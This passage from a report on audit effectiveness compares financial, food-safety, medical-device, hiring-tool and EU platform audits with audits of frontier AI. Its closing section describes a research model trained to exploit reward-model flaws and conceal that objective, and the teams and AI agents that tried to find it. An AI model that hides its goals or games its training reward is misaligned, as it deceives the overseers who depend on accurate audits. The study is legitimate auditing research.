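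The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he was given no further explanation. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said that Balesni had carefully removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni, who had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI systems, wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety before its near-term interests. The letter also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow third-party safety monitors inside the company.

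The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, and Korbak's explanation is only his side of the story. Both sides could be partly right, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while trying in good faith to help an outside investigator.

The researchers feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from speaking freely. That could happen even if the dismissals were justified, because staff who don't know where the limits are may decide to tell an auditor as little as possible. This would do the most harm to an AAL-2 audit, which relies on interviews across the company. Before an audit starts, the developer and the auditor could agree in writing which employees may speak to the auditor, what they may share without asking, and who decides unclear cases. Employees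 would also need a protected way to report anything the agreement left out, since legal protection for auditors would not necessarily cover the staff who talk to them.

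## How often audits find faults in older industries

Financial auditors have much of what AI auditors are asking for. US law has required yearly audits of listed companies since the 1930s, the accounting rules are detailed, and an auditor who cannot see the records can refuse to give an opinion. Their results are therefore a fair guide to what AI auditing might achieve once it matures, and they are mixed. Inspectors still find many audits that rest on too little evidence, and someone else usually notices a fraud before the external auditor does.

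### What inspectors find in audit files

The PCAOB inspects US audit firms with at least 100 listed clients every year, and smaller firms at least once every three years. Its inspectors examine a selection of each firm's audits and list their most serious findings in Part I.A of a public report. The share of inspected audits with such a finding is the firm's deficiency rate.

In August 2026 the PCAOB published its 2025 results for the six largest audit firms. Inspectors found deficiencies in 8% of the Big Four audits they examined (Flook, *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*, 2026). The rates were 5% at Deloitte and EY, 9% at PwC and 13% at KPMG. They were much higher at the other two firms, with 33% at Grant Thornton and 34% at BDO. Across all the firms the PCAOB inspects, the rate was 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024 (Thomson Reuters, *Preliminary Inspection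 Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*, 2025). The rate for audits of brokerage firms was even higher, at 66% in 2025 (Bloomberg Tax, *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says*, 2026).

A Part I.A finding means that the auditor signed the opinion without enough suitable evidence, but the accounts may still be correct. For example, an auditor might have accepted a manager's estimate of a factory's value without testing the assumptions, and the estimate might still be accurate. The Center for Audit Quality (2026), an industry body, counts 312 inspected audits at the six firms, with an average deficiency rate of 13%, or about 40 audits. It found only one restatement connected with the inspected audits.

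But accounts can be wrong without anyone restating them. In their study of Arthur Andersen's former clients, Dyck and colleagues estimate that 41% of large US companies misreported in an average year around 2000, not counting clerical errors, and that only about 13% did so in a way that later came to light. So we can infer little from the single restatement about how many of the 312 sets of accounts were right.

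The Big Four's improvement is so large that it has raised doubts about the inspectors. Their combined rate was 26% in 2023 and 20% in 2024, then fell to 8%. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the odds of the latest drop happening by chance at 1 in 14,000, and calculates that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%. The auditors may have improved. But under the second Trump administration, the Securities and Exchange Commission has replaced all but one member of the PCAOB's board, which it supervises, and cut the board's budget. Audit firms can also challenge draft findings in private, so outsiders cannot tell whether the board removed any.

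The blog post describes this explanation as speculative. Its trend also starts in 2022, which leaves out the Big Four's rate of only 12% in 2020, so 8% is less extraordinary than it looks. Still, a deficiency rate depends on both how strict the inspectors are and how good the auditors are. Anyone who supervises AI auditors will have the same trouble interpreting a falling rate.

### Who finds fraud first

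The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, regularly surveys its members about cases they have worked on. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases worldwide in which people defrauded the organisation they worked for. External auditors were the first to detect 2% of them. Tips accounted for 43%, internal auditors for 15% and managers' reviews for 13%. More than half of the tips came from employees, and most of the rest came from customers, suppliers and anonymous sources.

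Of the organisations, 83% had external audits of their financial statements, so external auditors had plenty of opportunities to detect fraud. Even if every fraud they detected first was at one of these organisations, they were first to detect only about 2.4% of the frauds there (2 ÷ 83).

Auditors do better at large listed companies, though they still find only a small share of frauds. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) traces who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004, using about 800 news articles on each. Of the 152 cases not exposed by the company's own management or board, auditors exposed about 10%. Employees exposed 17%, short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) about 15%, the media and industry regulators 13% each, and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%.

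Dyck and colleagues explain this pattern by who is likely to learn of a fraud and who gains from reporting it. Employees may come across fraud during their ordinary work, while outsiders have to look for it. Employees can also gain more from reporting fraud in health care, where they exposed 41% of frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care companies bill the government for much of their work, and US law lets a person who reports fraud against the government keep 15% to 30% of the money it recovers.

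Auditors know a lot about their clients but gain little by exposing fraud. Half of the auditors who revealed a fraud lost the client within the year or shortly afterwards, compared with normal turnover of about 5%. Some had exposed the fraud by resigning, so part of this turnover was voluntary. Employees who exposed fraud often fared worse. Of those who gave their names, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their jobs change significantly.

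These findings make the chilling effect that the dismissed OpenAI researchers feared more worrying, since employees may be an AI auditor's best source.

### Why a low share does not make audits useless

Financial audits are not meant to find most of the kinds of fraud in the ACFE cases. Nine in ten cases involved theft or misuse of the organisation's assets, with a median loss of $100,000, and only 6% involved false financial statements. An external auditor gives an opinion on whether the accounts contain errors large enough to matter to their readers, and a $100,000 theft from a company with billions in revenue is too small to matter to them. The frauds that external auditors were the first to find tended to be larger. Their median loss was $334,000, compared with $138,000 for frauds detected through tips, although the auditors' figure comes from only 37 cases.

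If a bookkeeper reports a fraud in March that the auditor would have found in June, it counts as the bookkeeper's discovery. The share of known frauds that auditors found first therefore understates the share they would have found eventually.

These figures don't measure deterrence, because they include only frauds that someone committed. In an invented example, employees would commit 100 frauds a year without audits, and the prospect of an audit deters 40 of them. People discover 30 of the remaining 60, and auditors are the first to find 3 of those. The auditors' share of discovered frauds is 10%, but audits have prevented 40 frauds, more than the 30 that were discovered. Nobody knows how large this effect is for company accounts, because nearly every large company has an audit and there is little to compare them with. The experiments with Danish taxpayers and Indonesian road projects do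 show, however, that the threat of an audit can change behaviour.

The study of Arthur Andersen's former clients gives a better estimate of what auditors miss. Dyck and colleagues made a separate calculation for the kind of fraud that auditors expose, either directly or by qualifying their opinion. They put the detection rate for these frauds at no more than 29% in normal conditions.

Earlier research cited in Calvin's doctoral dissertation at Duke University (2017) suggests that auditors also miss most material weaknesses, which are gaps in a company's controls serious enough to let a large error or fraud into the accounts.

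Auditors can find more problems when the rules make them responsible for looking. In October 2002 a new US auditing standard gave auditors more responsibility for detecting fraud. In the 1996–2004 cases, their share of the frauds exposed rose from 6% before the change to 24% afterwards. The new standard may not explain all of the increase, since it came just after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, which would have made any auditor more careful. But the increase suggests that auditors had been missing some frauds because they did not think it was their job to look. The scope and criteria of an AI audit could similarly affect how many problems it finds.

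### Whether inspecting auditors improves their work

Until 2002, US audit firms reviewed each other's work. Congress then created the PCAOB, whose inspections began in 2003 and reached different firms at different times. Researchers could therefore compare companies whose auditors had been inspected with companies whose auditors had not.

Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, used share prices to measure how far investors trusted the accounts. When a company announces a profit that differs from what analysts expected, its share price moves. If investors trust the figures more, the same surprise should move the price further. In simplified form, the relationship is

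price reaction = a + b × earnings surprise

The price reaction is the share's return over the three days around the announcement, adjusted for market movements. The earnings surprise is the actual profit per share minus the median analyst forecast. The number b, which Gipper and colleagues estimated from many announcements, measures how strongly investors respond to the surprise.

Gipper and colleagues compared clients of the large US auditors with foreign companies listed in the United States, whose auditors the PCAOB was not yet inspecting. After the inspections, b rose by almost 20% relative to this group, so a surprise that once moved a share price by 5% would now move it by nearly 6%. The small audit firms provided a cleaner test, because the PCAOB spread their first inspections over three years. Gipper and colleagues compared firms the PCAOB had already inspected with firms still waiting,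 and again found a significant increase.

Other reforms came at about the same time, including new rules on companies' internal controls. But the effect was even stronger at companies exempt from those rules, and it was not concentrated among Andersen's former clients, whose accounts investors had most reason to distrust. Both findings make it more likely that the inspections were responsible. Two of the three researchers held positions at the PCAOB, one as a research fellow and the other as an adviser, but it did not fund the study.

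The 20% measures investors' trust, which could rise without auditors finding any more faults. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) looked more directly at what auditors reported. Among foreign firms auditing companies listed in the United States, it compared those the PCAOB could inspect with those whose governments barred inspections. The firms open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might not survive and to report material weaknesses, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. The two groups had not observably differed before the inspection programme existed.

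If auditors give more warnings only because they have become more cautious, false alarms should rise too. DeFond and Lennox tested for this in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* and found that after critical inspection reports, auditors gave more negative opinions on clients' internal controls, and that the additional opinions were warranted. Audit fees also rose, so companies paid for at least some of the improvement.

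How often inspectors visit audit firms may also matter. Tanyi and Litt (2016), in *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection*, found that clients of audit firms inspected every year were less likely to misstate their accounts than clients of firms inspected every three years. This evidence is weaker because the firms that the PCAOB inspects every year are those with the most clients, and they may differ from the rest in other ways.

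The Gujarat experiment simultaneously changed who paid the auditors and who checked them. The US studies add some evidence that checking helps even when the client still pays the auditor. Those studies cover large, established audit firms that already had a reputation and a licence to lose, so inspections might have less effect on a new AI audit firm that has little reputation or licence to protect.

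### A "superior" rating for a contaminated peanut plant

Food companies often require their suppliers to pass a private safety audit. In March 2008 an auditor from AIB International, a US food inspection company, visited the Peanut Corporation of America's plant in Blakely, Georgia, and rated it "superior". Later that year, salmonella in the company's peanut products began to make people ill. US health authorities counted 714 cases in 46 states and said the infection might have contributed to nine deaths.

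*The New York Times* reported in March 2009 that the Peanut Corporation's plant knew when the auditor was coming, and that he had less than a day to check a site handling several million pounds of peanuts a month. He was an expert in fresh produce and did not know that peanuts could easily carry salmonella. The audit did not require him to test for it. Kellogg, a major customer, relied on audits like this one, but the Peanut Corporation paid for this one itself.

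The audit was therefore weak on all four things an audit needs to succeed: scope, access, recognition and the incentive to report. A better-informed auditor with the same instructions would still not have tested for salmonella. The company's own tests had repeatedly found it, and the company had shipped products anyway, so reviewing its laboratory records might have exposed the problem faster than touring the building. But an auditor would have had to confirm with the laboratories that the records were complete. In 2015 a US court sentenced the company's former chief executive, Stewart Parnell, to 28 years in prison for his part in the fraud.

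A competent inspection could find serious problems at Peanut Corporation. Nestlé sent its own staff to inspect the company's plants in 2002 and 2006 and refused to buy from it both times, according to documents a House committee released in 2009. In ISO/IEC terms, these were second-party checks, because Nestlé was inspecting a supplier whose mistakes could damage Nestlé's own products. This supports the idea that a customer with a lot to lose may look harder than an independent auditor whom the supplier pays. But it is only one case, and few of an AI developer's customers have the skills to inspect a frontier model.

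### Breast implants with the wrong silicone

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants across Europe with a certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body. TÜV had assessed the company's quality management system and design documents since 1997. For years, PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. French regulators discovered this in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. About 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants.

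TÜV announced its visits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the unapproved silicone before the auditors arrived. The documents described a compliant product, but the company was making a different one. An auditor could have exposed the difference by taking implants off the shelf and analysing the gel, or by comparing the number of implants sold with the amount of approved gel PIP had bought. A German patient who sued TÜV argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud.

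The European Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty under the law at the time to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. French and German courts have reached different conclusions about TÜV's liability. The EU now requires notified bodies to visit makers of medical devices unannounced at least once every five years and test samples of their products.

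Like EY at Wirecard, PIP's auditors needed evidence that the company did not control. An AI auditor could get such evidence by buying access to the public service under another name and comparing its answers with those of the audited model, which would be equivalent to testing an implant from the shelf.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The two features that did the most damage in these cases are also present in AI. Companies know far more about their systems than any auditor can learn, and they usually choose and pay the auditor. Nothing about AI makes these problems easier to solve. Stein and colleagues compared nine audit regimes and found that public bodies were more involved where the information was sensitive, checking was expensive, the risks were uncertain and outsiders could suffer serious harm. For example, US authorities take part in every stage of certifying aircraft,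 but they leave most of the work on radio equipment to private auditors and assess only the auditors themselves. Frontier AI is more like aircraft than radio equipment on all four counts.

AI auditors will also lack some of the clear standards that auditors in older industries use. A laboratory can test whether peanut butter contains salmonella or whether an implant contains the approved gel, and nobody disputes what the result means. Accountants have detailed rules for recording a sale. But there is no comparable agreement on which test result would make a frontier model too dangerous to release, so even a thorough audit could leave people arguing about whether a finding is a fault.

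The things these older audits examine also change slowly. A company's accounts for last year stay the same while the auditor examines them, and a peanut plant with a leaking roof in March probably still has one in June. PIP's implants became a different product only because the company was cheating, whereas routine updates can have that effect on an AI product.

Older industries keep long records of their failures and can learn from them. Public health laboratories traced salmonella cases in dozens of states to one company by comparing the bacteria, and surgeons reported implants that ruptured. The PCAOB has more than 20 years of inspection results, and researchers can check auditors' opinions against later restatements and bankruptcies. Frontier AI has few well-documented incidents. When someone is harmed, investigators may struggle to establish whether the model caused it, or even which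 version was running.

AI models are easier to audit than a peanut processing plant in one respect, because a developer can preserve a model and give several auditors identical copies. They could test it thousands of times, and a second team could examine the same version a year later. Researchers can also put a known fault into a copy of a model to see whether auditors find it, without endangering anyone. Financial auditors have no practical way to run the same test by planting a fraud in a real company.

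## What audits of deployed algorithms have found

*Gender Shades* (2018), one of the most influential audits of an AI product, was done without an invitation from the companies it tested. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, labelled each by sex and skin tone, and ran them through three commercial services that classify a person's sex from the face. Overall, the services were right about 90% of the time. Their error rates were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and between 20.8% and 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

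*Actionable Auditing* (2019), a follow-up by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini, repeated the test on the companies' new versions and added two more companies.

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 test | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2018 test |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
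| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

The three companies named in the first audit improved sharply, while Amazon and Kairos, which it hadn't tested, did about as badly as those three had before. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the publicity led to the corrections. Amazon and Kairos may also have improved since 2017, and the named companies may already have been working on the problem. Both rounds used the same photographs, so a company could have tuned its service to them.

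Buolamwini and Gebru could test the services without the companies' cooperation because anyone could buy access and the two researchers knew the right answer for every photograph. Hiring software is harder to test from outside. Employers use it privately, each applicant learns only their own result, and outsiders don't know who applied. New York City therefore passed a law to make employers publish figures on the software's results.

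### What New York City requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using an automated tool to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city unless an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Enforcement began in July 2023. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

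The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. The employer or vendor can still choose and pay the auditor.

The law applies only if the employer relies heavily on the tool. Under the city's rules, that means using its output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or letting it overrule other conclusions. For example, the law would apply if an employer gave the CV tool's score a weight of 40% and two other criteria 30% each, but normally not if it gave the score 40% and an interviewer's rating 60%.

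The audit must report an impact ratio (a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group) for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. In an example from the city's rules, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the impact ratio for women is 0.98. The combined categories look less even, as three of the 14 show.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
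|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

Under the four-fifths rule, US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a rough warning sign of discrimination. In the city's example, only Native American women fall below that line. But the auditor could lawfully leave out their ratio, because the rules allow this for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The statistical reason for the exemption is that a single selection can change a small group's ratio a lot. If the tool had selected just one more of the 17 women, their ratio would have been 0.90. But the exemption also means that the smallest groups can be missing from the results year after year.

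If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. The law requires only this comparison, which can miss differences in who gets an interview. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 14 of those are men, then 6% of women and 14% of men get an interview, a ratio of 0.43.

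Local Law 144 does not forbid any audit result. In another of the city's examples, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" has a ratio of only 0.33 for Asian women. An employer that posted this result and gave the required notices could keep using the tool without breaking this law, although other discrimination laws would still apply. The city relied on publicity, hoping that applicants would avoid unfair employers and that employers would choose fairer tools.

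### Who publishes an audit

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked whether applicants could find this information. In the autumn of 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. The researchers drew the sample mainly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about low-paid work.

Researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Even among the 267 employers with openings in New York City at the time, only 14 had posted a report and 12 had posted a notice.

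The other employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer with no report might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool doesn't influence decisions enough for the law to apply. It might also be waiting for an auditor, have hidden the report deep in its website, or have commissioned an audit and kept the result to itself. Only some of these cases are breaches, and outsiders cannot tell them apart. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that replied to their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

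Employers also have a reason to withhold bad results. The researchers calculated that the penalty for ignoring the law is at most $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published ratio below 0.8 would give the plaintiff evidence. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer published a report with ratios below 0.8 and later took it down, though perhaps only because it had stopped using the tool.

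Of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports, only nine were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Auditors in the companion study thought many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail that rule. Employers withholding bad results could explain the difference. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and 40 get a bad result. If all 60 employers with good results publish but only four of the others do, the public sees 64 reports, of which 6% are bad, even though 40% of all the audits were. Nobody knows the real numbers, and Wright and colleagues say their evidence is consistent with this kind of selection but cannot prove it.

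### What the published audits contain

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of the reports themselves. The team, which included researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union, spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, each of a particular tool and type of job. Only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies had published one. Eleven firms did the audits, and three of them, Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI, produced 56% of the reports.

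Three-quarters of the reports used historical data from real applicants. Another 16% used test data, which the city allows when there is too little historical data, and the rest didn't specify which they used. Some of the test data could not have revealed any bias. In at least one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. In another, the test data gave every group the same selection rate.

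Auditors who use historical data may pool it from several employers that use the same tool, and the reports seldom say how much came from the employer that posted the audit. This is a weakness because employers set their own cut-off scores, so a tool that is fair at one company can be unfair at another. The researchers also found identical results in reports posted by different employers. All of these reports came from DCI, and almost all concerned tools from the vendor HireVue. Pooling may explain the identical results, but the 116 audits probably represent a smaller number of separate examinations.

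Just over half of the audits (53%) contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This can be consistent with Wright and colleagues' count of only nine such ratios in 386, because each audit contains many ratios. The city's own selection example has 23. If each had a 2.3% chance (nine in 386) of falling below 0.8, independently of the others, about 42% of audits would contain at least one. The later study also covered more reports. The low ratios appeared only when auditors divided applicants by race, or by race and sex together, and not when they compared men with women overall.

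More than half of the audits reported at least one ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest group's selection rate. Most of these errors arose because auditors disagreed about which groups to consider when finding the highest rate.

Missing information about applicants was a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several the unknowns far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and another *x* applicants are of unknown background, the group's true selection rate lies somewhere in this range:

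s ÷ (a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (a + x)

Suppose the CV tool selected 250 of 500 men and 225 of 500 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's was 0.90. Suppose also that the vendor doesn't know the sex of another 100 applicants. If all 100 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's rate would be 225 ÷ 600, or 37.5%, and the ratio would fall to 0.75. If all 100 were women and the tool selected them, the ratio would rise to 1.08.

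The researchers applied the worst case to the published audits that disclosed enough information and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the worst case is unlikely. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed that the unknown applicants belonged to each group in the same proportions as the known ones. Readers can't tell how close either figure is to the truth, because applicants who decline to state their race may differ from those who answer.

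Some auditors and vendors still drew confident conclusions. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group.

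A more careful auditor could have avoided several of these faults within the existing rules, for example by refusing to present random scores as evidence about a tool or to pass a tool when most of the data was missing. Other faults come from the rules themselves. The law requires auditors to measure scores against the median and lets employers rely on pooled data. Even a very good auditor who followed it exactly could miss a bias in who gets interviewed, because the bias would fall outside the audit's scope.

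### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, but it mostly waits for complaints. Its page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* invites the public to report employers that skip the audit, don't post a summary or don't give notice. But applicants who never receive a notice may not know that a tool screened them. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the department's head at the time told the city council that the department had received few complaints. She also said that it was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the work.

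In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement and called the system ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), state auditors called the city's public hotline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer the call was about. A low number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were obeying the law.

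The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. Several of these may concern the same company. If all 17 were real breaches, the city had caught about 6% of them. The department had not used its formal workbook for such reviews or asked the city's technology office for help, though both were available.

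The city took the 32 names from lists of companies with published audits, compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. Neither review therefore covered employers that used a tool but published no audit, where the most serious breaches would be. Better auditors would not help with those employers, since an auditor must be hired before examining a tool.

The department told the state that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, consult the technology office, check that companies renew their audits every year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint,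 or to investigate all the problems the state had identified. Timko and Schmidt, who summarise this reply, work at DCI and so have a commercial interest in stricter enforcement.

Sources disagree about whether the department could do more under the present law. Wright and colleagues say the law gives it no proactive powers of investigation, whereas the state's auditors concluded that it may enforce the law proactively but rarely does. Either way, the department needs no special power to read published reports or to ask a large employer with no report whether it uses a tool.

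The department has become more active in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously led consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, and that the mayor has given the department more money and staff. The department also has a new research and analytics division for complex investigations. Levine's early priorities include algorithmic decisions, pricing, subscriptions and worker protections, so the department will have to divide its attention between hiring tools and other matters.

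New York City's bias audit law still has the same gaps. The city's *Local Law 25 of 2026* orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect the city's own employees but does not change the bias audit rules.

Other states have not copied the audit requirement. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) explains that Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from New York City's but requires detailed notices instead of bias audits. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and required them to tell employees when they use AI, but it does not require audits either. New York City makes employers measure disparities but does not forbid them. A law that both required audits and prohibited discriminatory effects would attach consequences to the audit's findings, though it would also give employers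 a stronger reason to avoid or hide them.

### Yearly audits of the largest online platforms

The European Union has avoided New York City's uncertainty about who is covered. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Commission publishes a list of very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it meets its obligations, such as handling reports of illegal content, explaining how its recommendation algorithms work and reducing risks to the public. Because the list is public, a missing report would be an obvious breach. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the rules.

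Nineteen providers published their first reports at the end of 2024. The platforms choose and pay their auditors, and most hired one of the Big Four accounting firms. X instead used FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia used Holistic AI, one of the most frequent auditors in New York City. The DSA forbids fees that depend on the result and bars an auditor from selling the platform other services on the same subject for a year before and after the audit.

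Under the Digital Services Act, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, an audit opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. KPMG's *2024/2025 Digital Services Act Audit Report Analysis* (2026) compares the first two years of audits.

| Opinion | First year | Second year |
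|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The overall results were much worse. *From regulation to reality*, an article in KPMG's magazine Compact, reports that 18 of the 19 platforms received an adverse or qualified overall opinion in the first year. Both sets of figures can be right because auditors grade each obligation separately, and failing one is enough to make the overall opinion adverse or qualified. If a platform had 25 obligations and an 11% chance of failing each, independently of the others, its chance of passing them all would be 0.89²⁵, or about 5%, which is roughly one platform in 19.

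These auditors were willing to give paying clients bad news in public, which the pollution auditors in Gujarat usually did not do. One reason may be that the DSA expects a platform to respond to a negative opinion with a plan to fix the problems, so the opinion starts a process instead of ending the platform's business. The auditors are also large firms with other clients, and they know that the Commission will read their reports.

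The reason for the improvement in the second year is less clear. Platforms may have fixed the problems auditors found, as the law intends, but auditors may also have become more lenient, or platforms better at preparing evidence. KPMG sells these audits, so it has an interest in showing that they lead to progress.

Audit results also depend on the criteria used. The DSA often uses general words such as "timely" or "effective", and DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) notes that some audit reports disclose benchmarks the platforms had set themselves. If one platform promises to answer reports of illegal content within 72 hours and takes 60, while another promises 24 hours and takes 30, the slower platform meets its benchmark and the faster one fails. A rising share of positive audit opinions could therefore partly reflect easier targets.

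Some obligations are also hard to check from documents. Solarova and Pecher (2026) examined how selected audit reports handled three of them: the limits on profiling children, the duty to explain recommendation algorithms, and the ban on using sensitive data to target advertising. They point out that little is known about how auditors work or how effective they are. An auditor can confirm from a policy and a settings page that a platform says it has switched off personalised advertising for under-18s. To test whether it has, the auditor would need to open accounts as teenagers with different interests, record the advertisements each one sees, and check whether they differ by more than chance. Buolamwini and Gebru ran this kind of experiment, but accountants have less experience with it than with reviewing controls.

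*Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) studies the audit reports of 19 platforms and search engines as a possible answer to long-standing doubts about the data platforms publish about themselves. The audits can settle those doubts only if the auditors test the underlying records, for the same reason that the auditor of the CV tool needed a source outside the vendor's control.

### What the auditors declined to judge

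An auditor that cannot reach an opinion on part of the DSA must explain why. The most important gap is that auditors often gave no conclusion on obligations the Commission was already investigating. KPMG reports that these investigations still limited overall conclusions in the second year. The three grades in KPMG's comparison add up to 100% in each year, so the comparison appears to leave out whatever the auditors did not grade.

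An auditor has an understandable reason to withhold an opinion while the European Commission is investigating. The Commission may have evidence that the auditor hasn't seen, and a positive opinion followed by a fine would be embarrassing. But the Commission tends to investigate where it suspects the worst problems, so readers lose the auditor's opinion where they need it most. In its rules for these audits, the Commission wrote that auditors have a special role in assessing compliance "early on", which they can hardly play if they stop once an investigation begins.

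This also removes the best test of whether the audits are accurate. A later Commission decision can be used to check an auditor's opinion only if the auditor gave one. Nobody appears to have systematically compared auditors' opinions with later Commission findings. In the clearest single case, the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 over its paid blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to its data. This case is of little help because the Commission had announced preliminary findings on all three in July 2024, months before X's first audit report came out. An auditor that agreed with them would not have shown that it could find such breaches by itself.

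The EU could fix this by letting auditors submit a confidential conclusion on each obligation under investigation, so that they don't have to contradict the Commission in public. The Commission could then publish the conclusion alongside its own decision. After a few years, there would be enough cases to estimate how often auditors miss breaches, at least among those the Commission pursues.

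## How well auditors find faults in advanced AI models

There is no long record of official findings on frontier models to check auditors' opinions against, so the best evidence comes from tests in which the organisers plant a fault in a model and therefore know what auditors should find. Most of these tests concern alignment, meaning whether a model reliably acts as its developer intends.

### A model with a hidden objective

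In the best-known test, Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and co-authors trained a model on fake documents about invented flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The model learned to exploit such flaws to get high scores, and further training taught it to conceal this objective. Four teams of people who did not know the objective then searched for it, and three found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026).

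That result is encouraging, but with only four teams, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 99%. The test is also hard to repeat, because there are few experts to recruit and a team that has learned the answer can't search for it again.

### AI agents as auditors

In July 2025, Anthropic described AI agents that could repeat the same search from an identical starting point. Its investigator agent could chat with the model, search the training data and read the model's internal calculations. It found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. In one successful run, the agent used evidence from inside the model to guess that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it.

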